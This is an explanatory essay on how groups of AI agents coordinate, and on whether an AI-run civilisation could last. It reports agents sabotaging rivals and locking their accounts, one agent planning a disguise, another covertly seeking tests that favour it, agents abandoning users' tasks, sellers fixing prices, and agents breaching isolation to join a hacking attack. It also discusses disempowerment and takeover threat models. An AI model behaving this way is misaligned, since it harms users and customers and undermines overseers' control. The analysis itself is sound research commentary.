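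Willis and colleagues compared smaller models from three developers, so their results do not show whether larger ones would do better. Their simulated users also could not build a reputation, make agreements or punish anyone. Human societies rely on all three to sustain cooperation in large groups.

### When rules matter more than intelligence

Good rules can sometimes help a group more than better members can. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave groups a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, no one of which was enough to solve it. Under the best rules, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model each received four different cards and wrote down what they showed. The system checked each record against the original card and combined the valid ones into a shared table. A fifth call to the model then chose an answer.

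This group was 58 percentage points more accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without the rules. The rules worked by bringing all the important clues together. A larger model may reason better, but it can't use clues it doesn't receive. Accuracy was 26% when only three agents reported two cards each, 96% with four cards each, and 100% when the group covered all 16 cards.

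The puzzle favoured this kind of solution because only one answer was possible once all the cards were in the table. But rules also helped with a different problem, in which several reports repeated the same mistake. Checking each claim against the evidence made the small model 68 points more accurate than the large one, which tended to treat repeated claims as confirmed.

Rules work only if violations can be detected. In Han's simulation of agents that might lie, auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits could not detect false reports, penalties made no difference, however severe they were.

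Stronger models sometimes did not need the rules. On three other tasks, working rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than broken ones did, but they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. These tasks differed from the clue puzzle and had only ten trials per condition, so the results do not show that Claude could have solved the puzzle without rules.

A similar test by Anthropic suggests that the most capable models can share evidence fairly well by themselves. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the facts needed to choose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the others. But a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so even the best groups sometimes failed to use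 what their members knew.

### Whether newer models settle conflicts better

Anthropic also tested several generations of its Claude models as teams of up to 80 programmers building a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted with one another, and most never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 managed both to work on shared files and to get most of its changes accepted. (All the games were bad anyway.)

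The differences were larger when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its own version of the program as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone.

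Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. However, some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before negotiating, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force sooner.

Peace between agents can also go against what their users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and let the winner take over the program, so the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in the language Rust had quietly looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

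These results are encouraging, but they come from one developer, whose newer models differ from its older ones in training as well as capability. If Anthropic trained the newer models to handle conflict better, greater intelligence alone would not guarantee the same improvement.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a test of how AI models behave when escalation could destroy both sides, unlike a server lockout, which agents can usually reverse. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model could choose an action ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

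At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in completely, though some temporarily reduced their use of force. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when it faced a deadline.

The 95% rate should not be treated as a prediction, because it depends on the game's deadline and its definition of winning, and because a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. All three models were advanced, so the games do not show whether greater capability makes nuclear use more or less likely. They do show that a model can be good at planning and anticipating an opponent but still lack the restraint that deterrence depends on.

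### When good coordination is the danger

Cooperation can benefit a group of agents while harming everyone outside it. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, they began fixing prices at their customers' expense almost as soon as they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings.

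Coordination can also help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A group running Mythos Preview found 266, while a group running the less capable Opus 4.8 found 41. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A hostile group could use the same skills to break into systems instead of helping developers repair them.

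It is less clear how much of this success came from working together. Mythos Preview agents working separately found only 21 flaws, but they processed about a quarter as much text and searched a smaller part of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. They found mostly different flaws, so an attacker or defender would find more by using both.

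The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of the OpenAI agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and files, and many joined the attack. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack would probably have been smaller if the agents had been as bad at working together as those in many of the experiments.

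## Whether an artificial civilisation would be harder to destroy

AI agents that can cooperate to attack a company may one day cooperate well enough to run an economy without people. Such a civilisation would not need harvests or clean water, and it could copy its members in seconds. These advantages would protect it from many of the disasters that ended human states, but would help less against disasters it caused itself.

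### How an AI-run institution could last for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that keeps the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution. They use *lock-in* to mean an event that settles some important feature of the long-term future, such as human extinction or the permanent enforcement of one set of values by a world government.

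Past states fell to invaders, rebels, successors with different aims, and new technologies that favoured new values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The argument that an artificial civilisation would be harder to destroy is an attempt to rule out these causes one by one.

| Step | What AI makes possible | Threats it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Storing a whole mind, which later officials can restart and question | Ageing, death and disputed succession |
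| Error correction | Detecting and repairing damaged data | Slow corruption of knowledge and instructions |
| Stable goals | Resetting AI systems to a tested state and checking them against older copies | Gradual changes in values |
| Dispersed backups | Keeping software, machines and supplies in many places | Local disasters and most natural global ones |
| Enforcement | Staffing the police and army with loyal AI systems | Coups, revolutions and new rivals |

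Error correction relies on comparing copies. Suppose each stored digit has a chance p of becoming wrong before the next check. If a computer keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has the probability

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three copies of a piece of information each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each stage on several machines.

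A perfectly stored mind may still change its goals once it starts learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart unchanged copies of the original to judge difficult cases, and give each copy the arguments in a different order. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy or halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about keeping goals stable than about copying or backups. Their proposal also assumes that people first learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, although they would only need to do this for human-level systems, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods.

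Backups work well against natural disasters because an AI civilisation would not need food. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines running on nuclear power could keep going. Ordinary viruses also could not infect them.

Enforcement could mean assigning each person an AI system to watch them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall steeply and think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

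They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it would face few new situations if it were willing to stagnate. If it never met a stronger alien civilisation, they think it more likely than not that it could last a trillion years.

### A thousand copies with one flaw

Majority voting removes errors only if the copies fail independently. If the original design contains a flaw, error correction will preserve that too. Suppose each unit of an essential system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and the civilisation loses the system only if every unit fails in the same year.

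| System | Chance that every unit fails in a given year |
|---|---|
| One unit | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent units | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 independent units | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 copies with a common flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling them all | about 1 in 10,000 |

The thousand copies are no safer than two independent units, and adding another million would not make them safer. Over 10,000 years, their shared flaw has a 63% chance of destroying the system.

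Today's language models make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, so more capable models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by comparing models.

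Even independent models would give the same wrong answer fairly often, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They scored pairs drawn from 38 models on a scale where 0 means no more shared error than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167 on average, and pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086. Choosing unlike models might therefore halve the shared error beyond chance, but they have not tested whether this makes a group more reliable.

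Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A standard formula shows how little extra copies may add. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

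n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand about 1.5.

Using models from different developers may not help much with forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, though, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

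The best evidence that variety helps comes from software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-defence program many times, using different models and programming languages. The researchers then ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. But at least two versions failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. An experiment in 1986 had found that human programmers also made the same mistakes as one another.

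Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. Variety therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reduction expected from independence, but left more than a hundred times as many failures as independence would have.

None of these failures could have destroyed a civilisation, and future systems may be less alike. But the argument for lock-in has a problem that better models would not remove, because the easiest way to keep goals stable is to use identical, frequently reset copies, which are also the most exposed to a common flaw. The civilisation could instead use two designs with unrelated flaws. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 1 in 100 million. But the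 civilisation would then have to ensure that two different kinds of mind kept the same goals.

### Chips, rivals and new discoveries

Software is much easier to back up than the industry it runs on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only one that sells a machine needed to make them. Both depend on long chains of other suppliers. If production stopped and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years and 99% in 44. Human survivors of a collapse could grow food with hand tools, but AI systems could not run without electricity and working chips.

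An AI civilisation could build complete chip industries on several continents, and eventually on other planets. The danger would be greatest early on, when it had replaced human workers but still relied on a few factories.

Enforcement has a similar weakness at the start. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution already has unchallenged military and economic power, but AI systems with different goals might fight before any institution gains it. In Anthropic's experiments, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another's work. A war could also destroy dispersed backups that would survive an earthquake, because an enemy can attack every site at once.

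Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid war by jointly building an AI system to enforce a compromise. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not given the system a secret loyalty. On the question of how much control an institution would need, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since centralised power might make a worldwide hack possible. Identical software would increase that danger.

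More capable systems would also make dangerous discoveries sooner. Backups on several continents would survive many weapons, but not an experiment that destroyed the planet, such as the one in Bostrom's strangelet example. Colonies around other stars would survive such an experiment. An institution could ban risky research instead, but a ban imposed too early might prevent the civilisation from ever leaving Earth, where the ageing Sun will make complex life impossible in one to two billion years. A civilisation that spread out before making a fatal discovery might have left the time of perils behind.

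### Whether people would survive with it

The steps that protect an AI civilisation do not necessarily protect people. After a large volcanic eruption, nuclear-powered machines could keep working while crops failed and people starved. An artificial civilisation could be secure even if humanity suffered any of the three outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: extinction, a civilisational collapse from which people can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but can never regain influence over the future.

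Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States and spend much of it on things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can vote, strike or refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have tended to disappear when they ruined the communities that held them. If AI systems do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, these restraints weaken.

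Competition would drive the change even if most people disliked it. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that relied on human soldiers would fear its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, can lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that people at first receive all income, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 30 years they are 81% richer but receive only 0.8% of all income. If the price of land has risen as fast as the economy, because AI companies want it for power stations and data centres,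 people can afford less than a hundredth as much land as before. Since growing food takes land, they could be unable to buy food even while they have excellent entertainment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would become dependent on the state just when it stopped depending on them. A government might still be generous, but it would have less reason to fear the consequences if it stopped.

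In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that they leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened, and so imagine a slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is why a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause major conflict before the technology arrives, and could slow, divert or reverse its spread.

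Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and who propose ways to measure and strengthen human influence. They answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken resistance. Timing probably matters most, because strikes work while employers need workers and mutinies work while governments need soldiers. Opposition that starts after AI has replaced both would have much less power. Early opposition could also turn violent, so Jedlička's argument implies a less predictable future but not necessarily a safer one.

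People could remain secure if good institutions lasted. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every source of change except democratic votes, or permanently protect basic human rights. But the same methods could preserve a tyranny, so we can infer little about how well an AI civilisation treats people from how long it lasts, or vice versa.

### What the silent sky shows

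If artificial civilisations were common and nearly indestructible, some should have spread across the galaxy. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light, a civilisation could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation. This conflict between the apparent opportunities for alien life and the lack of evidence for it is called the Fermi paradox.

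In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. This obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, may lie ahead of humans, or they may have already been lucky enough to pass it, for example at the origin of life. The easier the past steps turn out to be, the more likely it is that the filter lies ahead, and the worse humanity's prospects look.

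In 2024 the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI is the Great Filter. He argued that AI develops much faster than the ability to settle other planets, so it may destroy a civilisation while everyone still lives on one world. He suggested that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years, which would leave very few to detect at any one time.

An AI system that destroyed its makers could survive them. It might then build power stations in space or colonise other stars, and astronomers should be able to see the results. If 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy had built advanced AI, and each had just a 1% chance of producing something that spread visibly, the chance that none did would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Garrett's explanation for the silence therefore works only if artificial civilisations almost always perish too, or stay small or hidden, or if few civilisations ever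 build advanced AI.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence needs no such explanation. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each step, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. In one of the paper's examples, life has to pass nine steps, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If every step has the average probability of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations and will almost certainly have at least one. But if each probability is drawn at random from its range, about 21% of galaxies are empty, because a few very low values are enough to make life rare.

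Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on published scientific estimates, and the range for the origin of life is extremely wide. After accounting for the lack of visible aliens, they estimated a 53% to 99.6% probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy, depending on the method.

The silence is therefore weak evidence that AI destroys civilisations. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that other civilisations are too rare to notice and, independently, a 1% chance that AI always destroys both a civilisation and itself, and assumes that we would certainly see another civilisation if neither were true. The silence should then raise the 1% to only about 2%, because rarity explains it equally well and was much more likely beforehand.
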